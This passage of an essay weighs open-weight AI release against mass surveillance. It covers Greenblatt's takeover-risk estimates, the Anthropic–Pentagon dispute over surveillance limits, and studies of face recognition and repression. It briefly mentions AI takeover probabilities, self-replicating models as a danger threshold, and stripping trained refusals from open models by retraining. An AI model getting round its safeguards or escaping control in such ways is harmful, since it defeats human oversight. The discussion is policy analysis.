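Greenblatt values the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Even so, he thinks releasing these models probably does more good than harm, because open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more people than the weapons would kill.

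He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Each year of open release would then have to reduce that expected loss by only one part in 16,000 to make up for 100,000 deaths. If the expected loss were a hundred times smaller, the reduction would have to be one part in 160, which is much harder to believe. The argument therefore depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks later AI will be.

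The benefits of releasing open models also depend on researchers using them. One reader objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous to release. Greenblatt replied that people do use fairly large models and will probably use larger ones. He accepts that the benefits would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

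He thinks open release will probably become bad once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the same is probably true, though he is less sure, once models can significantly speed up research on new biological weapons. Below that level of capability, he still calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for release, but he advises people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against it.

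Greenblatt's numbers don't come close to justifying freedom tags. If the added risk is about 0.1% a year, surveillance that stops nine in ten attacks would remove about 0.09% a year, so it would do more harm than good if it added more than that to the risk of something equally bad. A pandemic like Covid would also kill only about a fortieth as many people as Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity. The case for surveillance would be stronger if much of the risk came from far worse pandemics.

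But premise 5 is about what governments would do, not what they would be justified in doing. An attack that killed 100,000 people might persuade voters to accept cameras everywhere, even though it would be far too small to devastate civilisation. Bostrom expects "warning shots" to create that kind of support. So premise 5 can fail even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

### Four degrees of monitoring

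A frightened government has choices between doing nothing and watching everyone:

| Measure | Whom it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Developers | Models whose makers avoid the tests, and abilities the tests fail to reveal |
| Monitoring AI use | Users of hosted models | Anyone who runs a downloaded model |
| Controlling materials | Buyers of certain equipment and supplies, and staff of some laboratories | Attacks that need only common materials or a computer |
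| Watching everyone | The whole population | Misuse by the governments that do the watching |

Testing involves no surveillance of the public. Amodei wants it for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says it would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China has no interest in biological terrorism either. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca, he said developers should release every model they can that does not carry such risks, but that spreading the most powerful ones indefinitely could make the world unstable.

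Monitoring AI use affects far more people than testing models does, and it is impossible once people run the model themselves. Open weights therefore remove one of the milder measures. If a dangerous model passes the tests and its weights are public, the government has to look for attackers by tracking purchases or watching people.

Controlling materials can work without watching the public if the weapon needs something rare. It has helped with nuclear weapons because few people can get enriched uranium, but it would not work against a bomb that could be made from glass and batteries. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine, and that some laboratories could run background checks on their staff. Greenblatt wants much better screening of DNA orders and thinks developers of open models should remove virology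 from the training data. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not last.

Computer chips are another material that governments could control. Buterin rejected slowing or pausing AI in a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). By January 2025 he was describing an emergency brake, for use if legal liability for harm proved too weak. Large industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. This could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. It would not affect home computers, so it would avoid much of the private monitoring that Howard feared, but it also would not stop someone from running a dangerous model already small enough for a laptop.

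Broad access therefore justifies mass surveillance only if tests miss a dangerous model, its users need no rare materials, and defences arrive too late. Governments may start watching everyone before all three conditions are met. After an attack, having software read everyone's messages would be cheap and could start within weeks. Fitting air filters in every school would take longer, even if it did more to stop the next virus.

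## Suppliers, shared access and law as limits on surveillance

A government that wants software to read everyone's messages needs a supplier, which may refuse. If the supplier agrees, judges and legislators with good AI of their own might catch the government misusing the software, or a law might forbid the surveillance. None of these checks requires everyone to have access to AI. Supplier refusal had its first serious test in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude models.

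### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

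Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

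The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Ford, 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). But the Pentagon rejected a company's right to set the terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company's leaders had once proposed that officials call them in real time to get an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that a company may decline the government's business, but creates "operational uncertainty" if it supplies essential AI and keeps control over lawful uses.

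Even if the Pentagon did not want mass surveillance, a ban on it might still have restricted what the Pentagon could do, because the two sides may have meant different things by the word. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, explains that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. Parnell could therefore have been sincere and still have left room for what Amodei feared.

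On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, replying that Hegseth was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, under two different laws. According to Amodei, it had never before applied the label to an American company.

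### The contracts that replaced it

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes", but the company also says it will not allow mass domestic surveillance. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the first version of the contract protected only "private information", which did not cover data bought from brokers. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance, including with purchased data.

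Laperruque, who works on surveillance law, doubts that this is enough. The new clause prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, but agencies that buy data in bulk usually treat any data on Americans as incidental. He gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military obtained location data on 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

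OpenAI can, however, monitor the use of its models more closely than Anthropic could. It says it runs them in the cloud, with classifiers that it controls and security-cleared staff who help to oversee their use. Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers ran on systems where Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's ban was broader than OpenAI's, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had no technical means of enforcing it. Reliable protection would need both a broad ban and a way to detect violations.

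By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complains that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in the agreements. In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved from Claude to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model.

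### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that a contract was "very close". She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

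An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found that Anthropic could not change a model after delivering it, but Anthropic trains each new version and could build a refusal into the next one. The Pentagon and its contractors test new versions before using them, so such a refusal would be harder to hide, though not impossible.

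For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures of Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Vincent reported that month that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed several rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

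### How much a refusal protects

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of refusing to take part in some surveillance project. If the government depends on that company, the refusal stops the project four times out of five. If the government can ask eight such companies and each decides independently, the chance that they all refuse is

0.8^8 ≈ 17%

Competition among AI companies protects a hospital from high prices, but it also helps a government find a willing supplier.

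Real companies do not decide independently. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and engineers who share a professional norm could make several companies refuse together. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that punishment will make other companies more reluctant to refuse the Pentagon.

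A government can use an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. The developer can forbid surveillance in the licence, but a security ministry can ignore that and, with a little retraining, remove any refusals trained into the model. One of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, Reflection, develops open models. Anyone who relies on suppliers to restrain governments therefore has a reason to prefer closed models, at least for capabilities that open models do not yet have.

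But refusal also leaves a private company deciding what an elected government may do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that people's privacy should not depend on "closed-door contract negotiations" or the whims of companies. A company that refuses to help with surveillance this year might agree next year under a new chief executive. It might also refuse something that voters have good reason to want.

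Much of this worry disappears when the government can easily find another supplier, because a company that declines a contract then exercises no more power than a printer who turns down a job. Its refusal constrains the government only when nobody else can do the work, which is also when refusal protects people best. So a supplier can reliably stop a government only if it has a degree of power that people who fear domination should not want any company to have.

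### Sharing capabilities among independent bodies

Forethought proposes giving strong AI capabilities to several bodies that do not answer to the same person, so that courts, legislatures, auditors and rival AI companies can match what the executive has. This avoids relying on one company's conscience. The proposal is meant to prevent exclusive access, one of the three risk factors for coups that Forethought names. It also makes the other two, secret loyalties and singular loyalties, easier to detect.

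For example, an intelligence agency might make 200,000 searches of a database each month, and a court might want to check that each one had a lawful purpose. At ten minutes per search, this would take more than 200 full-time staff, so courts have usually looked at a small sample. AI lowers the cost of this checking as well as the cost of surveillance, so a court with a model as good as the agency's could examine every search and send the doubtful ones to a judge.

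Besides the model, the court would need a legal right to see the agency's logs and some way to tell whether the agency had altered them. It would need fewer copies of the model than the agency, because checking a search takes much less work than conducting the surveillance behind it. Equal access therefore helps an overseer more than it helps a dissident, who has no right to see the agency's records and no power to punish anyone.

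Sharing AI with perhaps a few hundred institutions is also less dangerous than giving it to everyone. If a capability could help someone make a virus, a parliamentary committee can use it in a secure office without making it available for anyone to download. Defenders of open weights point out, however, that a ruler may capture these institutions. Better AI does not make their members braver, and they can check a ruler only while they remain independent.

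Project Glasswing comes closest to a trial of selective sharing. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. It gave access to organisations that could find and repair flaws in important software, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had briefed senior government officials beforehand and later gave agencies access too. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos at about the time the Pentagon was defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

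| | Forethought's proposal | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop any small group from dominating | To repair software before attackers find the flaws |
| Who receives the AI | Bodies that can check the executive and one another | Mostly technology companies, maintainers of important software and government agencies |
| Who should choose, or chose | Ideally rules that no single recipient controls | Anthropic |

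Anthropic's selection made sense for repairing software, since a company that maintains a browser can protect hundreds of millions of people with one repair. A constitutional court does not maintain software, so there was no obvious reason to include one. Glasswing therefore tested only part of Forethought's idea. It showed that a company can share a powerful model with a limited group, but not that the group will restrain anyone. If anything, an agency such as the NSA, whose work includes surveillance, gained a capability that the bodies meant to oversee it may not have had.

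The Stimson Center objects that restrictions of this kind concentrate power over AI in a few companies. Its objection is mostly about who decides who gets access. A hospital group or a small country that Anthropic left out had no criteria to cite and nobody to appeal to. Anthropic could fairly answer that no public body was ready to choose in April, and that waiting for one would have left the flaws unrepaired. That is a good defence of a hurried first selection, but a weak reason to make every later selection the same way.

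Letting the government choose who gets access would not solve the problem. After Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June, the Trump administration decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 back first, so the executive was choosing who could match its own capabilities. A legislature could instead give certain institutions a legal right to access, for instance the courts that supervise surveillance, the opposition's members on intelligence committees and the state auditor. Neither Anthropic nor a president acting alone could then take that access away. The right would also have to cover computing power and staff, since the auditor could not make use of the model without them.

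### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

All these checks work better when the law clearly forbids something. In the United States, the law on location data is unclear. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But many apps record a phone's location and sell it to data brokers, who resell it to anyone willing to pay, including federal agencies.

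The location data that agencies buy usually comes without names, but an analyst can still identify a protester by finding a phone that was at a demonstration, seeing where it is kept at night, and looking up who lives at that address. No judge is involved. Laperruque reports that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that such purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and that no independent court has ruled on the question. People rarely find out that an agency bought their data, so hardly anyone can sue.

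In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on the bill. Montana adopted a similar rule for its state and local authorities in 2025. In September 2026 EFF was still complaining that Congress had left people's privacy to private companies. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends including rules in the next annual defence bill, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has called for binding law on AI in national security.

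Opponents of the 2024 bill argued that it would deny American police information that foreign governments and advertisers could still buy. But the harm depends partly on what the buyer can do with the information. An advertiser who learns that someone attended a demonstration can show him an advert, whereas the police can question him, search his home or arrest him. A law that covered only the government would still let foreign intelligence services buy the data, which is a reason to restrict the brokers as well.

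In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models to surveil Americans in this way. Anthropic's contract prohibited this, and OpenAI's amended contract partly prohibits it. A statute against it would cover every supplier, including any willing to sell the service, as well as open models that no supplier controls. Companies would also not have to choose between helping with surveillance and losing the government as a customer.

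### The European rules on biometric identification

The European Union's AI Act restricts particular uses of AI, whoever supplies the model. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which mainly means checking the faces of people walking past a camera against a list. Since the same date it has also banned the mass collection of face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and systems that infer people's political opinions, religion or trade union membership from their faces or other biometric data.

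The ban on real-time identification has three exceptions. Police may use it to look for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find someone they suspect of a serious crime that is on a fixed list and punishable by at least four years in prison. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

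The EU AI Act has looser rules for identifying people from recordings than for identifying them in real time. If police film 50,000 demonstrators on Saturday and run the faces through software on Tuesday, the Act does not treat this as real-time use, although it does count short delays that police introduce to get round its ban. Police may not search recordings indiscriminately, without any link to a crime or a specific threat, and they generally need approval within 48 hours when they search for a suspect. But these safeguards are among the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027. Until then, demonstrators have to rely on older data-protection law, which lets police process biometric data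 only when strictly necessary.

This gap matters more to demonstrators than the ban does. The arrests in Moscow showed that a government does not need to identify protesters during a march to frighten them.

Hungary soon showed how governments might test the EU AI Act's limits on facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned gatherings, a minor offence that is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Civil-rights groups argued that the software worked quickly enough to count as real-time identification, which would make its use illegal. A huge crowd marched in June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise the participants. It is hard to tell how much of that decision was due to European law and how much to the size of the crowd.

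The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European version of the Pentagon dispute would largely fall outside it. National constitutions and human-rights law still apply to Europe's most powerful surveillance agencies, but these are roughly the kind of law that Amodei considered out of date.

### Whether the public should decide directly

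People who want to democratise the governance of AI often hope for more than statutes of this kind. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI.

He begins with legitimacy. People can demand a say when an institution exercises power over them that needs democratic justification, but many uses of AI, such as recommending films, exercise no such power. This argument is convincing for much of AI, but surveillance is among the uses it fits worst. A police force that identifies demonstrators is using the state's power to coerce, which needs a public mandate if anything does.

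Himmelreich also thinks broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, since legislatures, regulators and courts already govern technology. The history of purchased location data suggests otherwise, at least in America. The House vote came six years after the *Carpenter* decision, and two years later the Senate had still not voted. A citizens' assembly could decide a question that a legislature keeps postponing, but only if its decision were binding. This would require level 4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale for judging democratic promises, at which a binding process starts automatically. For instance, any agency that wanted the location histories of more than 100,000 residents might have to put the plan to such an assembly. Members would need access to secret information, so the assembly might have to meet partly in private.

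Another objection is that participation takes time and money, so people with plenty of both tend to dominate it. A cleaner with two jobs, who may be more likely to encounter the police, has fewer free evenings for public hearings than a retired lawyer. Choosing participants by lottery and paying them would reduce this unfairness. Participation would still take time and money, so it is better suited to a few decisions about whole populations than to every software purchase.

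Himmelreich's remaining objections are harder to answer. He argues that participation focused on AI is morally short-sighted, can create new problems, and is the wrong response to the injustices that make people call for it. An assembly deciding whether police may use facial recognition at protests may never ask whether they should keep lists of protesters at all. A majority that feels safe can also vote to watch a minority it distrusts. If 5% of the population belongs to that minority, an assembly of 100 would include about five of its members. Better procedures cannot protect them if the other 95 disagree, so they need rights that a majority cannot vote away and courts that will enforce those rights.

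Himmelreich wants the agencies that carry out collective decisions to work more democratically, for example by giving reasons and answering for their mistakes. He does not conclude that experts or companies should decide. Surveillance requires similar accountability. A duty to give reasons would have obliged the US government to publish its legal argument for buying location data, and a journalist, a judge or an assembly could then have challenged it.

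The great advantage of democratic governance over wide access to AI models is that it can stop a ministry from collecting data. Its weakness is that a government that has captured parliament and the courts can repeal the rules, whereas dissidents would still have the models they had downloaded. But some rules still have an effect for a while after they are repealed. If a law has required agencies and data brokers to delete location histories after a month, a new ruler who repeals it will still have no location histories showing who attended last year's demonstrations.

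## What studies have found and what evidence is missing

Old location histories make a ruler more dangerous only if they help the police stop future demonstrations. Economists and political scientists have looked for this effect mostly in China, where the government installed surveillance systems in different places at different times. This lets them compare places that already had a system with places that did not yet have one. Nearly all of their data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the findings concern cameras, police databases and the internet rather than language models.

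### Face recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether Chinese police buy face-recognition software after unrest, and whether the software then prevents further unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 face-recognition companies. They then compared China's prefectures, the administrative areas one level below provinces, quarter by quarter.

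When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), its police bought 0.20 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. A fast-growing city may have both more strikes and a richer police force, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to help rule out such explanations. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that these predictors explained, the effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. The weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere.

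It is harder to establish whether the software works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The prefectures with the most software could have the most unrest even if it works well. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly weather that favours unrest affected prefectures with different amounts of the software. Where police had an average amount of face recognition, a one-standard-deviation shift towards such weather was associated with an increase in unrest of 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more of the software, the increase was 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter smaller.

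Cameras alone made no detectable difference, but where the police had bought a lot of both cameras and software, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. This is the most direct evidence for the complementarity argument, because the same software did more for a police force that had more cameras to connect it to. The police's opponents had no AI, so the evidence does not show that the police gained more from it than their opponents would have.

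The weather is close to random, but the distribution of police software was not, and a prefecture that bought a lot of it might also have had more competent officials. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. They found that neither this AI nor past unrest weakened the effect of the weather. These checks make other explanations less likely, but the evidence is not overwhelming, because the main result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions they report and passes it in the other two.

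Their count of unrest also relies on news reports. If surveillance frightened journalists into reporting less unrest, the software would seem more effective than it was. They answer that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that the study's figures are close to those of Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control.

Two other findings are relevant to how far AI could entrench a government. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is an early sign that AI can reduce a state's need for human enforcers. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including some for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Demand for surveillance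 therefore helped to fund better AI. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability has so far rested mainly on AI.

### Selling surveillance abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, by companies from 36 countries to buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies made 215. After accounting for the buyer's wealth and China's trade in other advanced technologies, the study found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. It found no such pattern in American sales.

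Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance technology from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. That chance had not been rising in the years before the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more when they had unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies therefore do seem to buy surveillance technology because people are protesting.

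It is much less certain that the purchases keep these governments in power. Of 21 countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy. Of 23 that bought little, five did. The difference could be due to chance. If the six transitions had fallen on the 44 countries at random, the heavy buyers would have had one or none of them about 11% of the time. Beraja and colleagues themselves suggest that the purchases and the decline of free elections may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. The same governments also bought more Chinese weapons in those years. In addition, a signed contract doesn't show that the system worked.

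### Police databases and political prisoners

Surveillance can change how a government treats people even without advanced AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examines the Golden Shield Project, in which China's Ministry of Public Security linked population records, internet monitoring and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the government booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

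About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005 and about 280 had not. County governments in the prefectures that had completed it then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% more than those in the other prefectures, depending on the statistical method. The data end in 2007, so they cover only two years after the change.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in waves that ended in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu counted political detentions from human-rights organisations' lists, which contain 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. The average was 0.13 detentions per county per year, and the cameras added about 0.095. That is a big proportional increase, but only about 63 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. One would expect small numbers if the police use surveillance to find a few organisers.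 The lists also omit arrests that no organisation heard about.

The harm to everybody else may have been greater. Xu estimates that the first phase led a typical county government to spend about 29 million yuan a year more on security and 31 million less on welfare than it otherwise would have. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell who its opponents are has to keep most people reasonably content, but once it can identify the organisers, it can arrest them and save the money. If this is right, surveillance also harms people who have never thought of protesting, and counting protests or arrests would not reveal that harm.

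By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the rest. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most of the dissidents or because dissidents had learned to hide. Someone who looked only at the 2017 figures might conclude that the cameras had had no effect.

### What happened with the internet

The internet resembles broad access to AI more closely than police cameras do, because governments and their opponents both use it. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) compared government killings in different parts of Syria during the civil war. The violence was more often aimed at particular individuals where people had internet access, and more indiscriminate where access was limited. Gohdes argues that people's online communication helped the security forces identify targets, especially in areas the government did not fully control.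 The government made it harder for the opposition to organise when it cut the connection, but it also lost that information. CPH Tech Policy Brief, which summarises Gohdes's later book, calls Syria arguably the first country to use the full range of digital controls in this way.

The Syrian government may have restricted the internet in places where it was already planning a massacre, so comparing places with different levels of access cannot prove that access changed the killing. But the comparison suggests that a government may have good reason to let its opponents keep using a tool it can monitor. For example, a ministry that can read a chatbot provider's logs might prefer that dissidents keep using the chatbot.

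Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød (2019) studied protest in autocracies using data on internet traffic in 1,564 cities in 61 countries between 2005 and 2012. Cities with more internet use had fewer protests. But once a protest had started, the internet helped it continue and spread to other places. This resembles Dragu and Lupu's model, in which better technology lets a government stop more movements early but can make the surviving ones stronger.

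Another political scientist, Kris Ruijgrok, compared more than 130 countries between 1990 and 2013 and found that protests increased with internet use. Both results could be right if the internet helped protesters at first and governments later learned to monitor it. The results might also differ because one study compared cities and the other compared countries. Even with twenty years of data on the internet, researchers still disagreed about whether it increased or reduced protest.

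Weidmann and Rød's earlier study, *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, found no effect of the internet on moves towards democracy during roughly the internet's first two decades. It also found that the regimes most determined to prevent an independent public sphere were more likely to introduce the internet. Simple comparisons between countries are therefore misleading, because the rulers of a country where a technology spreads early may expect to control it.

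| Study | Technology | Period | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues on unrest | Face recognition | 2014–2020 | Chinese police |
| Beraja and colleagues on exports | Surveillance AI | 2008–2021 | Mostly governments and their contractors |
| Xu | Databases and street cameras | 1994–2017 | Chinese police |
| Gohdes | Internet access | Syrian civil war | Both sides, where the government allowed it |
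| Weidmann and Rød | Internet access | 2005–2012 | Both sides |

The studies of China and of exports measure what happens when a state gains a tool that its opponents lack. They don't test whether the opponents would be safer if they had it too, which is what people disagree about with AI.

### Research since language models

Newer studies have mostly examined other questions. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. They asked how acceptable people found four increasingly intrusive digital control measures, starting with cameras in public areas, and tested how awareness of the state's intentions changed the answers. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka note that authoritarian governments largely conceal digital surveillance and censorship and use propaganda to make them seem normal. The study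 used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to examine how people reacted emotionally when given revealing information about these controls.

Hidden surveillance can catch people who have not taken precautions, but surveillance frightens people into staying at home only if they know about it. Software that reads everyone's messages might therefore have little effect on behaviour until the first arrests. Surveys are useful for studying this, but people who fear the government may be careful about what they tell a researcher.

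In a 2026 study, Sania and colleagues compared six government AI systems. They could include only systems with enough public documentation in English, so the most secret ones are missing. They did not try to measure how much any system affected outcomes.

None of this research measures whether language models have made protest more or less likely to succeed. The evidence on language models consists mainly of individual cases.

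### What governments and activists have done with AI

In its reports on misuse, OpenAI said it had banned Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests. Its investigators believed the tool ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so the developers seem to have used a hosted model to build the system and a downloaded one to operate it. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for comparing travel bookings with police records, to give early warning of journeys by Uyghurs. The Golden Shield Project was doing something similar with train tickets twenty years ago.

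AI Safety Cape Town's *The Impact of Decentralising AI on the US-China Arms Race* describes a 2024 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had written papers about adapting Meta's Llama model for military intelligence and policing, although its terms forbade military use. In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described how Chinese authorities and companies were building AI into censorship, policing, courts and prisons. It also reported work on language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which would let the state monitor conversations that few of its officials can understand.

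Activists have used the same technology. In Kenya in June 2024, opponents of a tax bill built chatbots that explained its clauses and listed corruption allegations against politicians. The president withdrew the bill after huge protests. Later that summer, Venezuelan journalists began presenting the news through AI-generated newsreaders so that the police could not recognise them on screen.

### Why such cases do not add up

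Counting these stories wouldn't show which side AI helps more, because their effects could differ greatly in size. One police system that identifies 10,000 anonymous critics could matter more than a hundred groups translating their leaflets faster, though one of those leaflets might also set off a revolution.

The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. OpenAI can see only people who use its own models, and it reports only those it catches. A police force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers won't appear in a threat report unless it makes a mistake. Groups that train activists have reason to publicise their successes, while an activist who went to prison because an AI assistant gave her bad security advice may never tell anyone. Journalists also can't report on a protest that never took place, which would be the secret police's greatest success.

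Even a well-documented case doesn't show what would have happened without AI. Kenyans organised largely through social media, and many were already furious before any chatbot explained the taxes. AI Safety Cape Town concludes that publishing Llama strengthened Chinese repression, but the research papers show only that people were working on repressive uses of it. Without Llama, Chinese police could have used Chinese models.

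Before the US Commerce Department reported on open models in 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already noted that the effects of such models were often ambiguous or hard to quantify, so people tended to rely on whichever benefit or risk mattered most to them. It asked for research on how far open models spread power within the AI industry, help rival states and enable misuse. To answer such questions about domination, researchers would have to decide in advance what they expect to see if each premise of the argument for broad access is true.

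### Measuring whether access ends exclusivity

Premise 2 is the easiest to track because researchers already measure the capability lag. A steady lag can hide a growing disadvantage when AI progress speeds up, so a better measure is the ratio between the lengths of the tasks that closed and open models can complete. That ratio is about 1.7 on Mozilla's estimates. A ratio that stays below two for several years would support premise 2, and a steadily rising one would count against it. The premise would also gain support if the largest companies' share of computing power fell from its present 71% while open models kept up, because more people could then run enough copies to matter.

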